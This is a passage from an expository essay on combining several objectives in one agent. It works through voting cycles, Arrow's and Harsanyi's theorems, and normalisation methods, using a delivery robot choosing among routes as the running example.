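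In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) tested lotteries designed on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. In 2020 Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that separates people's preferences from their mistakes. His results counted against both the idea that preferences are consistent and the idea that people choose the probable winner. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2023) replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had deliberately not predicted which way the cycles would run.

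All such evidence is hard to interpret because people's preferences can vary over time. Suppose someone ranks three options ABC on Monday, BCA on Tuesday and CAB on Wednesday. Each day's ranking is consistent, but an experimenter who records the most frequent choice in each pair will find a cycle, because this method is in effect a majority vote among the three days. *Identifying non-transitive preferences* tries to avoid this problem by using response times as well as choices. In both datasets it examines, some cyclic patterns remain that no combination of consistent preferences and random error can explain. So cycles within one person probably exist, but it is still unclear how common they are.

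### Options that vary in several ways

Combined preferences usually contain cycles when an agent can adjust its plan continuously in two or more ways, whereas a choice among three routes may or may not produce one.

Suppose the robot has two dials, each running from 0 to 100, that set its cruising speed and how far it will detour to avoid hills. The best setting is (30, 30) for safety, (70, 30) for speed and (30, 70) for energy, and each objective ranks settings higher the closer they are to its best one. The robot starts at (40, 40) and makes three changes. The table gives the distance of each setting from each objective's best setting.

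| Setting | From safety's favourite | From speed's favourite | From energy's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 40) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| (59, 59) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| (2, 59) | 40.3 | 73.9 | 30.1 |
| (2, 2) | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

Each change is better by two of the three objectives, yet the final setting is worse than the starting point by all three. This happens because each change brings a small gain on two objectives and a large loss on the third, and a majority vote does not account for the size of gains or losses.

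The robot can always find another change because the three objectives' favourite settings form a triangle. From any setting off the straight line through two of the favourites, moving straight towards that line brings the robot closer to both. No setting lies on all three of the lines along the triangle's sides, so there is always another setting that at least two objectives rank higher.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved the much stronger result that, when preferences depend on distance in this way and no option is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. Norman Schofield published a version for a wider class of smooth preferences in 1978, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of his proofs. The McKelvey–Schofield theorem has exceptions, such as when the three favourites lie on one straight line and the middle one beats every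 other setting.

The theorem concerns what a chain of votes can reach when every setting is available, so it doesn't imply that a vote on a short list will produce a cycle. Simulations with 201 voters and five candidates, placed in two or four dimensions, produced cycles in 2% of cases or fewer. An agent with three objectives and continuous settings is much closer to the theorem's conditions than to the simulations'.

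### Rankings that rule out cycles

The robot could not get into a cycle if it had only the cruising-speed dial to set. Suppose the three objectives' favourite settings are 30, 45 and 70. The objectives that favour 45 and 70 prefer 45 to any lower setting, and those that favour 30 and 45 prefer it to any higher one. The middle favourite therefore beats every other setting.

The rankings in this example are single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed on a line, in the same order for every objective, so that each objective ranks options lower the further they lie from its top choice on either side. With three options, this requires that no objective ranks the middle one last. The robot's original rankings are not single-peaked for any order of the routes, because speed ranks C last, safety ranks A last and energy use ranks B last.

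A small change to the town would meet the condition. If the footpath avoided the hill and took 50 watt-hours instead of 90, energy use would rank the routes C, B, A. No objective would then rank B last, and B would beat both A and C by two to one. When the list of options is short, a designer can check whether it meets the condition before relying on pairwise votes.

Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles. Amartya Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik found other conditions that guarantee a consistent majority. Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive Individual Indifference and Transitive Majorities*, extended their results to voters whose ties don't carry over from one pair to the next. For example, a coffee drinker may be unable to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but still be able to tell one from three.

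### Ways out of a cycle

Ranked pairs and Split Cycle break a cycle by discarding the weakest majority. With weights of 4 for speed, 3 for safety and 2 for energy use, the weakest is C's 5-to-4 win over A. Discarding it leaves A over B and B over C, which is speed's ranking. When three objectives form this pattern, the heaviest one always opposes the narrowest majority, so the result always matches the heaviest objective's ranking. With equal weights, the three majorities are the same size and both methods need a tie-breaker.

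An agent can instead keep a set of acceptable options and leave the final choice to another rule or a person. One such set is the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. This group contains all four routes, including the dominated D, because D beats C. Gustafsson discusses a stricter test, which excludes an option if another one beats it and also beats everything it beats. B beats both D and C, the only route that D beats, so this test excludes D and keeps A, B and C.

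This protects the robot only while all the routes are available. Gustafsson shows that an agent using the stricter test can still be exploited by the original series of trades. The robot may aim for C, since C is in the set, and swap B for A and then A for C. Once only C and D are left, the same test excludes C, and the robot ends up with D.

Finally, the agent can choose at random. Fishburn thought the usual aversion to cyclic preferences was unjustified. He describes a way to compare lotteries that works even when preferences over single options are circular, and traces it to Germain Kreweras in 1961. When applied to majority votes, the method compares two lotteries by the average margin between the options they draw. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in this comparison.

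For the three routes with equal weights, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of taking A, B and C. Every pairwise win has a margin of one vote. Against taking A for certain, the lottery gains a vote when it draws C and loses one when it draws B, so its average margin is *c* − *b*. Against B the average margin is *a* − *c*, and against C it is *b* − *a*. None of these may be negative, so *c* ≥ *b* ≥ *a* ≥ *c*, and all three probabilities must be ⅓. Adding D doesn't change the lottery, which beats D on average and gives it no probability.

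With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The same calculation gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9, each proportional to the margin between the other two routes. Speed still has the most influence, but it no longer decides every trip.

With equal weights, the lottery averages 14 minutes, 3.3 close calls per thousand trips and 63 watt-hours. But the robot takes the main road on a third of its trips, and a safety officer may find that road's 6 close calls per thousand unacceptable whatever the average. The robot must also draw once and keep to the result, because whichever route it draws, another will rank higher on two of its three objectives, and reconsidering would put it back in the cycle.

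## Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply to one agent with several objectives?

Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda count can select a different route when a route it had not selected closes, and strict priority lets one objective decide almost everything. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that no rule that uses only the objectives' rankings avoids all such faults.

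### What the theorem says

The theorem is about rules that combine several rankings into one, all of which may contain ties. The table translates the theorem's five conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them, into terms of objectives and options.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings. |
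| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every objective ranks A strictly above B, the combined ranking does too. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no objective whose strict preferences always prevail in the combined ranking. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every objective ranks A and B the same way in two profiles, the combined ranking of A and B is also the same in both. |

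Arrow proved that with three or more options and any finite number of objectives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Unrestricted domain alone is demanding, because the rule must work for every possible profile. Three routes can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three objectives have 13³, or 2,197, possible profiles.

Of Arrow's conditions, pairwise majority violates social ordering, the Borda count violates independence, and strict priority violates non-dictatorship. The theorem does not cover a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses the objectives' scores and not just their rankings.

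### Why the conditions conflict

The proof assumes that a rule satisfies the other four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. A group of objectives is decisive for A over B if the combined ranking puts A above B whenever every objective in the group does, regardless of how the other objectives rank them. Weak Pareto makes the group of all objectives decisive for every pair. The proof then narrows this group, keeping it decisive, until only one objective is left, and that objective is the dictator.

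The proof first shows that a group of objectives that is decisive for one pair of routes is decisive for every pair. Suppose the combined ranking puts A above B when the group does, even if all the other objectives rank B above A. Take a profile in which the group ranks the routes A, B, C, while the others put B first and have A and C in either order. The combined ranking puts A above B by supposition and B above C because every objective does, so it puts A above C. By independence, the position of B cannot affect how the rule ranks A and C, so the group is decisive for A over C in every profile.

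A similar profile shows that the group is decisive for C over B. The group ranks the routes C, A, B, and the other objectives put A last. Every objective then ranks C above A, and the group is decisive for A over B, so the overall ranking must put C above B. Repeating these two steps shows that the group is decisive for every pair.

Now suppose that speed and safety are decisive together, and take the robot's original profile, in which speed ranks the routes A, B, C, safety B, C, A, and energy use C, A, B. Speed and safety both put B above C, so the combined ranking does too. There are two possibilities for A:

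- If the combined ranking puts A above C, speed has won that pair alone against both of the others.
- If it doesn't, then B, which is above C, is also above A, and safety has won that pair alone against both of the others.

Either way, the overall ranking follows one objective on some pair of options even though all the others disagree. By independence, the same holds in every profile with that disagreement over the pair. The spreading argument extends this to every pair, which makes that objective a dictator.

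The same method works for longer lists of objectives. Any decisive group of two or more objectives can be split into two parts. If one part has speed's ranking, the other has safety's, and every objective outside the group has energy use's, then one of the two parts must be decisive. Repeating the split leaves a single decisive objective.

### Can the objectives' rankings change?

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses several preference profiles. Varying the preferences is natural for voters, who can change their minds, but less so for one agent with fixed objectives.

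Writers have nonetheless applied the theorem to individuals since soon after Arrow published it. May took it as a reason to expect circular preferences whenever a person's criteria conflict. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause discussed the theorem and the individual decision-maker in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. The theorem can apply to two souls if Faust has at least three options. Kavka (1991) observed in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* that people commonly think individual choice is much less problematic, and that social scientists often assume a person's choices accurately reflect underlying preferences. That assumption doesn't help the robot, because it has three rankings and no overall preference yet.

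Susan Hurley gave the best-known argument against applying the theorem in this way. She was writing about moral values, but the argument also applies to a robot's choice of route. Route A ranks above route B on speed because A takes 10 minutes and B takes 12. B could rank above A only if one of those times changed, and then the robot would be comparing different options. A voter, by contrast, can come to prefer B even though neither option has changed. Philosophers say that value supervenes on the facts, meaning that two options cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way. If that is right, each objective has only one possible ranking of a given set of options, and unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle profiles that could never occur. Arrow himself said that a rule need only handle the profiles that can arise.

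Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, models one person's values as separate rankings and defends unrestricted domain by arguing that the rule should work for different people, who have different values, and that starting from the widest set of profiles makes it easier to see which restrictions help. A robot's designer could make a similar argument, since the same software may run in many towns and traffic changes from day to day.

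However, "Route A" then labels something that differs from day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading of the theorem is possible but not standard, and advises against it. This reading also makes independence much less attractive. Suppose that on Monday A takes 10 minutes and C takes 20, while on Tuesday A takes 19 and C still takes 20. If nothing else changes, each objective ranks A and C the same way on both days, so independence requires the rule to do the same. But the robot may have a good reason to choose A on Monday and C on Tuesday, because A saves ten minutes on Monday and only one on Tuesday. Hurley's objection is therefore strong if an option includes all its relevant facts. If an option is only a label, unrestricted domain becomes reasonable, but independence becomes hard to defend.

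### Theorems about a single profile

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that need only one profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike if each objective ranks both pairs the same way.

For example, speed ranks the routes A, B, C, and energy use ranks them C, A, B. Both put A above B, so by weak Pareto the combined ranking does too. Speed ranks both A and B above C, while energy use ranks C above both, so neutrality requires the same outcome for the two pairs. They can't both be ties, because A and B would then tie. The combined ranking is therefore either A, B, C, which matches speed, or C, A, B, which matches energy use. Either way, one objective settles every disagreement, and the argument uses only this profile. With more objectives, the single profile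 has to be varied enough to contain all the disagreements that the proof uses.

Neutrality rules out the ranking A, C, B because it ignores the size of each gain and loss. Choosing A over C saves 10 minutes and uses 20 more watt-hours, while choosing B over C saves 8 minutes and uses 50 more. A robot willing to use up to 4 watt-hours to save a minute would therefore have good reason to rank A above C and C above B.

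Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with an example about redistributing chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with two cases. In the first, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the proposal is to move a little of Peter's wealth to Paul. In the second, the same transfer is proposed, but Paul is rich and Peter is poor. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both. Hurley argued that the conditions behind single-profile theorems conflict with supervenience, just as Arrow's do. Single-profile theorems apply even though an agent has only one profile, but they rely on neutrality, which an agent with measured scores has little reason to accept.

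Philosophers have had the same dispute about how scientists choose between theories on grounds such as fit with the data, simplicity and scope. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of such choices. Michael Morreau showed in 2014 that single-profile theorems might sometimes apply to these choices. In 2015, however, he gave a reason to think that Arrow's own theorem does not.

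### Must one objective not always prevail?

A dictator among citizens is objectionable because everyone else is left without a say, but giving one objective that role wrongs nobody. Ranking objectives in strict priority makes the top one a dictator and satisfies Arrow's other four conditions, so a designer who is content to put safety first can accept such a ranking.

The word "dictator" can also mislead. Aanund Hylland pointed out that in a single profile, one person may agree with the outcome on every issue merely by being on the winning side each time. When ranked pairs combined the robot's five weighted objectives, it produced the ranking B, C, A, which was the same as safety's ranking. Safety was still not a dictator, because it had only 9 of the 23 units of weight and would have lost in other profiles.

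Weak Pareto is hard to reject if the list of objectives is complete. If an objective is missing, an option can rank highest on every listed objective and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the company has promised walkers to keep its robot off the footpath, but no objective covers the promise. The footpath could rank highest on every objective, and the robot should still stay off it. The company can fix this by adding the missing objective or making the promise a fixed limit.

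Social ordering looks more open to challenge, because a robot needs a choice and can do without a complete ranking. One way to relax it is to require only strict preferences to be consistent. If A is strictly above B and B strictly above C, A must still be strictly above C, but A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. Sen showed that some rules then satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Allan Gibbard found that all such rules have an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous strict preference always prevails and whose members can each veto any strict preference against their own. An oligarchy with only one member is a dictator. If all three of the robot's objectives belong to the oligarchy, their vetoes leave A, B and C tied.

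### Using more than the order

Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that society can observe people's preferences only among the options it actually has. This argument is weak for a robot, because its map software can estimate the travel time on a closed road as easily as on an open one. A better reason to avoid rules that violate independence is that they are vulnerable to manipulation, at least where someone could misreport a ranking.

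Sen proved in 1970 that using scores with meaningful differences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the scores are also comparable across objectives. Suppose the robot has times and energy figures but no way to compare a minute with a watt-hour. Its choice should then stay the same if an engineer gives either scale a new unit and a new zero. Routes A and C take 10 and 20 minutes. A change of scale can turn those figures into 0 and 1, 0 and 1,000, or any other pair in which A's number is smaller. The only fact that stays true under every such change is that A ranks above C on speed.

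A third approach would preserve more information. B's time of 12 minutes is one fifth of the way from A's time to C's in any unit, but under independence the rule cannot use B when it compares A with C. The scores therefore provide no more usable information than the rankings did, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies if each objective's scores have a meaningful zero. The engineer can then change only the unit, which preserves the ratio between two scores on the same objective, so the Nash product works without a common unit. A rate of exchange between objectives, such as 4 watt-hours per minute, also avoids the impossibility. Once scores are comparable, many rules become possible, including weighted sums and max-min. Justifying a particular rate is a separate problem.

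The robot can also choose by combining grades. Suppose route A is graded good on speed, terrible on safety and acceptable on energy use; B is graded good on speed, good on safety and terrible on energy use; and C is graded terrible on speed, acceptable on safety and good on energy use. The middle grade is acceptable for A, good for B and acceptable for C, so the robot takes B. With an odd number of objectives, at least three, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out.

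But "good" must mean roughly the same for speed as for safety. Grades therefore also need a common standard, although a coarser one than a rate of exchange between objectives. Morreau showed that if the thresholds for each grade may differ widely between judges (here, the objectives), grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

Engineers have argued over whether designers have such a standard. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 2000 that the theorem has only indirect relevance to engineering design, because designers explicitly compare degrees of preference across criteria, which Arrow's voters cannot do. Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that the theorem does apply to design decisions with several criteria. The disagreement depends largely on whether the designer's comparisons reflect anything beyond the designer's own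 judgement. Even if they don't, they give the rule more information than rankings do, so the theorem no longer forbids a consistent result.

### Is there a common currency?

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that people have any universal scale of value. In their view, people can compare options only with respect to a particular value, such as how good someone is at research. They describe two candidates for a university post. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If no wider value covers both research and teaching, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

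Walasek and Brown conclude that Arrow's theorem limits the consistency of individual choice, because scores that nobody can trade off against each other are no more useful than ranks. They illustrate the problem with three apartments ranked on seven attributes. Apartment 1 comes first on three attributes and the others on two each, and Apartment 1 also has the best average rank. But if Apartment 2 is removed, Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the seven attributes. They cite Arrow and Raynaud's book, which treated industrial criteria as voters, both on this point and for methods that become available when a decision-maker has more information than a ranking. They accept that such information, or single-peaked rankings, could avoid the paradox.

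As evidence, Walasek and Brown point to inconsistent trade-offs. In one experiment, the amount people paid to avoid pain depended heavily on how much money they had available. This shows that people lack a stable exchange rate between money and pain, but it doesn't show that no rate could be correct. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has objected that some trade-offs are easy. For example, a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that she could make the same choice by following a simple rule that never trades one value against another. That is possible, so easy choices don't settle the matter either.

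Some of an agent's objectives may be comparable while others are not. Two attributes are comparable if they serve the same value, so the robot's owner could convert minutes and watt-hours into delivery costs and still have no rate for converting close calls into money. This would reduce three objectives to two, but Arrow's theorem would still apply if the robot then used only the rankings by cost and safety. A designer can always set an exchange rate for close calls, and the robot will then choose consistently, but if Walasek and Brown's argument is sound, no such rate is the right one.

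### Several people with several objectives

The difficulty grows when several people each rank the options on several objectives. Suppose the café, the residents and the robot's owner each rank some proposed routes for speed, safety and energy use. If each of the nine rankings can take any form, they are equivalent to the rankings of nine voters. By Arrow's theorem, any rule for combining them that meets his other conditions makes one person's ranking on one objective a dictator.

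The political theorist David Miller suggested that separating the objectives helps, because people who disagree overall may still see each one in similar terms. Christian List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, tests this idea by assuming that people's rankings are single-peaked on each objective separately. A rule can then avoid making one person a dictator. For example, the three parties could take a majority vote on safety and use votes on speed and energy use only to break ties.

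But List proves that every rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence then has a dominant objective. If everyone strictly prefers A to B on that objective, the combined ranking puts A above B, whatever people think about the others. When the three parties agree completely on each objective, each objective acts like one voter. The three agreed rankings can take any form, because identical rankings are always single-peaked, so Arrow's theorem makes one objective a dictator. A further step extends that objective's power to profiles in which people disagree.

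List considers a fixed order of priority reasonable if people agree on it, but says they often disagree about priorities at least as much as about the options. He also reports that scores solve the problem only if they are comparable both between people and between objectives. An exchange rate between minutes and close calls isn't enough if nobody can compare the café's gain with the residents' loss.

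### Leaving some pairs unranked

An agent can also decline to rank some pairs. One cautious rule ranks an option above another only if it is better on at least one objective and worse on none. Among the robot's routes, including the 14-minute Route D that otherwise matches B, this rule ranks B above D and leaves every other pair unranked.

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. If A were as good as both B and D, then B and D would be equally good, but B is better than D. A can be unranked against both without contradiction.

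An objective may leave some pairs of options unranked, and Binder shows that this creates new difficulties. Suppose one survey finds route W faster than X, and another, using a different method, finds Y faster than Z. One safety inspection finds X safer than Y, and another finds Z safer than W. There are no other data. If an objective decides any pair that the others don't rank, speed puts W above X, safety puts X above Y, speed puts Y above Z, and safety puts Z above W. The result is a cycle, even though the two objectives never disagree about a pair. Binder proves that with two or more objectives and at least four options, any rule that gives objectives this power produces a cycle in some profile.

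A second theorem weakens the requirement. For each pair of options, there must be an objective whose ranking can determine the combined ranking when no other objective ranks that pair, but it need not be the same objective for every pair. Binder also requires the combined ranking to be consistent, and to keep A above B if the support for A over B doesn't weaken. With three or more options, these conditions imply that one objective determines the entire combined ranking. Whenever that objective leaves a pair unranked, so does the combined ranking, even if every other objective ranks the same option higher.

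Binder's solution is to restrict which profiles are allowed. If one objective favours A over B and the same or another objective favours B over C, then at least one objective must favour A over C. Under this condition, the cautious rule never produces a cycle, and no objective always prevails. The surveys and inspections do not meet this condition, because speed favours W over X and safety favours X over Y, but neither compares W with Y.

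Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not affect AI systems, because they may not face constraints such as incomparable preferences. He relies instead on theorems from population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. These theorems show that several plausible moral principles can together rank outcomes in a cycle. He therefore recommends partial or uncertain rankings for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people.

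Eckersley proves that leaving only one link of a cycle unranked never resolves the cycle. Suppose majorities of the robot's objectives rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If the robot keeps the first two preferences, it must also rank A above C to be consistent, so it can't leave that pair unranked. It has to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked.

He also considers an agent that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Any ranking of A, B and C must violate at least one of the three majority preferences, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least ⅓. The robot can reach this minimum by giving each objective's ranking a probability of ⅓. For a cycle with *n* links, the minimum is 1/*n*.

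An agent with gaps in its ranking still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to break the tie, though he admits that none of these is ideal. If the agent can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the most likely one when that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for help. In the robot's case, all three routes are equally likely to be best, so it would ask. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives.

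Treating unranked routes as equal is risky if the robot can change its mind. It could swap B for A, since neither is above the other, and later swap A for D for the same reason. It would then have D, although B dominates D. As with the money pump, the robot can prevent this by remembering the routes it has given up.

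## Can objectives measured in different units be added together?

An agent whose scores can be compared across objectives still has to choose among several rules. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for one of them, the weighted sum, on the basis of how an agent should treat risk. Even if his argument succeeds, the agent still has to find the right weights, which depend on the units used to score each objective.

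### Harsanyi's theorem

In this theory, a lottery is an option with an uncertain outcome, such as a route that takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes with probability 0.1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed axioms for preferences among lotteries. An agent must rank all lotteries without cycles, and a very small change in probability must not reverse a strict preference. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it must still do so when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. An agent that meets these axioms acts as if it assigned each outcome a number called a utility and chose the lottery with the highest average utility.

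The agent's attitude to gambles determines the utilities. Suppose that, judging by speed alone, the agent is indifferent between a certain 16-minute trip and a coin toss between 10 minutes and 20. If 10 minutes has utility 1 and 20 minutes has utility 0, then 16 minutes has utility ½.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states Harsanyi's theorem for an agent's objectives. Suppose each objective satisfies the axioms and so does the combined preference. Suppose also that the combined preference is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every objective is. Then the combined value V of any lottery *p* is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant:

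V(*p*) = *c* + *w*₁V₁(*p*) + *w*₂V₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙVₙ(*p*)

To see why, take two plans with utilities (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a third that is certain to give (5, 5). A coin toss between the first two averages 5 on each objective, so each objective ranks the toss and the third plan equally, and the combined preference must too. Because the combined preference satisfies the axioms, the toss's combined value is the average of the two plans' values. The value of (5, 5) must therefore be halfway between the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10). A lottery that gives the first plan with probability 0.7 averages (7, 3), and the same reasoning puts the value of (7, 3) seven tenths of the way from the second plan's value to the first's. The combined value therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two options, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant.

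The Nash product fails this test. It gives (5, 5) a value of 25 and each extreme plan a value of 0. If the agent multiplies the scores of each outcome, the toss is worth 0, so the agent prefers the certain (5, 5) although the two options are equally good on each objective. If it multiplies the average scores instead, the toss is worth 25, so the agent prefers the toss to both plans it might produce, which violates the axioms. Max-min has the same problem. A designer can still defend either rule by rejecting one of Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this sort of agreement condition. Such a person could object to the toss between two patients because it always leaves one with nothing.

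Under the theorem, the robot adds the utilities of different objectives, not their raw measurements. The utility of a delivery time, for example, can be 1 up to 20 minutes and 0 after that.

Weymark points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) that Harsanyi's theorem needs only one profile, so Hurley's objection to Arrow doesn't apply to it. Mongin (1994) later proved a version for many profiles. However, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities. If a robot's speed is scored using a one-in-ten chance that a level crossing is closed, and its safety using a one-in-two chance, the theorem can fail. Pitis suggests using the agent's own probabilities for every objective. The weights must also be the same in every state, which is a problem when objectives have different discount factors.

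### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi's "objectives" were people, and he took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that the theorem was first acclaimed as pathbreaking and that Amartya Sen later criticized it as hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Weymark developed this criticism, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection".

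Suppose Alice is indifferent between four days of holiday and a coin toss between none and ten. If no holiday has utility 0 and ten days has utility ​1, four days has utility ½. Four days might also give her half the welfare of ten. But each day might instead add the same amount to her welfare, so that four days give her 0.4 of the welfare of ten, and she might accept four certain days in place of a gamble that averages five only because she dislikes risk. A sum that includes her utility would then overstate how much the four days benefit her. Harsanyi's theorem uses only her ranking of lotteries, which is the same in both cases.

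Harsanyi replied that Sen would still be using the utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not pick out one exact scale, so he was free to choose one, and the dispute is about what the word means. Sen thought people could judge the size of gains in welfare by introspection. If Alice can tell that the tenth day adds as much as the first, her utilities may misrepresent a fact about her welfare, and Greaves's defence is weaker. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal fully answers the objection.

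The objection applies to a robot that adds up the utilities of the café, the residents and the owner, but not to one that only weighs speed against energy use, because speed and energy use have no welfare.

### The missing unit

Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't determine their values. A robot that will use up to 4 watt-hours to save a minute can meet his conditions, and so can one that will use up to 400.

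Utilities can't determine the weights either, because they have no fixed zero or unit. Speed's utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for trips of 10, 16 and 20 minutes could be replaced by 50, 40 and 30, and they would rank all gambles over those trips the same way. Changing an objective's zero doesn't affect which option has the highest weighted sum, because it adds the same amount to every option's total, but changing its unit can. Suppose two objectives have weights 0.55 and 0.45. Option A scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, while option B scores 0 and 10. A wins by 5.5 to 4.5. If an engineer doubles all of the second objective's scores, B wins by 9 to 5.5, although the new scores represent the same preferences.

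The delivery robot's choice of route can change with the unit it uses for energy. Adding up minutes, close calls and watt-hours gives 76 for Route A, 103 for B and 63 for C, and since lower is better, the robot takes C. If it records energy in kilowatt-hours, the totals are 16.06, 13.09 and 23.04, and it takes B. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, warn that a learning agent that adds up rewards has the same problem if one reward is in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". "Equal weights" therefore mean nothing until someone has fixed the units. Greaves explains that one can always choose units so that Harsanyi's sum needs no weights.

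The same difficulty arises for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Many philosophers advise such a person to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons to choose it. The person multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory, which is how likely they think it is to be true, and adds up the results. Each theory corresponds to an objective and each credence to a weight, but the theories don't come with a shared unit for choiceworthiness.

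If we find a common unit for two theories by picking a case on which they seem to agree, the result can depend heavily on which case we pick, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Total utilitarianism values the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism values welfare per person. If we treat the two as agreeing about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size, because there are billions of people. If we instead treat them as agreeing about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism decides almost every such choice.

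### Rescaling by range or by variance

Normalisation sets the units by a formula. Range normalisation gives each objective's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*)

Variance normalisation measures how far each option lies from the objective's average, in units of its typical spread:

(*u*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the mean of the objective's scores, and *σ* is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If an objective scores all options equally, both formulas divide by zero, but the agent can leave that objective out because it ranks no option above another.

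Range normalisation turns the robot's figures into these scores:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Energy use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the robot takes B. Variance normalisation gives totals of −0.21 for A, 0.30 for B and −0.09 for C, so B wins again. Neither result changes if an engineer switches from watt-hours to kilowatt-hours.

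The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories. Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that it would be just as reasonable to equalise other distances, such as the gap between the mean and the worst option (Sen's example) or between the mean and the best (Sepielli's). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because they treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory scores four options 10, 0, 0, 0 and another scores them −10, 0, 0, 0. The gap between the mean and the best is 7.5 for the first theory and 2.5 for the second. Making these gaps equal would give the second theory three times as much influence over whether to choose the first option.

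They aim to give theories an "equal say", meaning that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They argue that range normalisation fails this test as well. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation treats one lie under the second theory as being as bad as moving from the best outcome to the worst under the first. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory falls to 0.000001%.

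Variance normalisation gives theories that divide options into two big groups less influence than range normalisation does. Suppose one theory scores 50 options at 1 and 50 at 0. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so its best and worst options are 2 standard deviations apart. Another theory scores 98 options at 0, one at 1 and one at −1. Its standard deviation is about 0.14, so its best and worst options are about 14 standard deviations apart. Range normalisation makes the two gaps equal, while variance normalisation makes the first about a seventh of the second.

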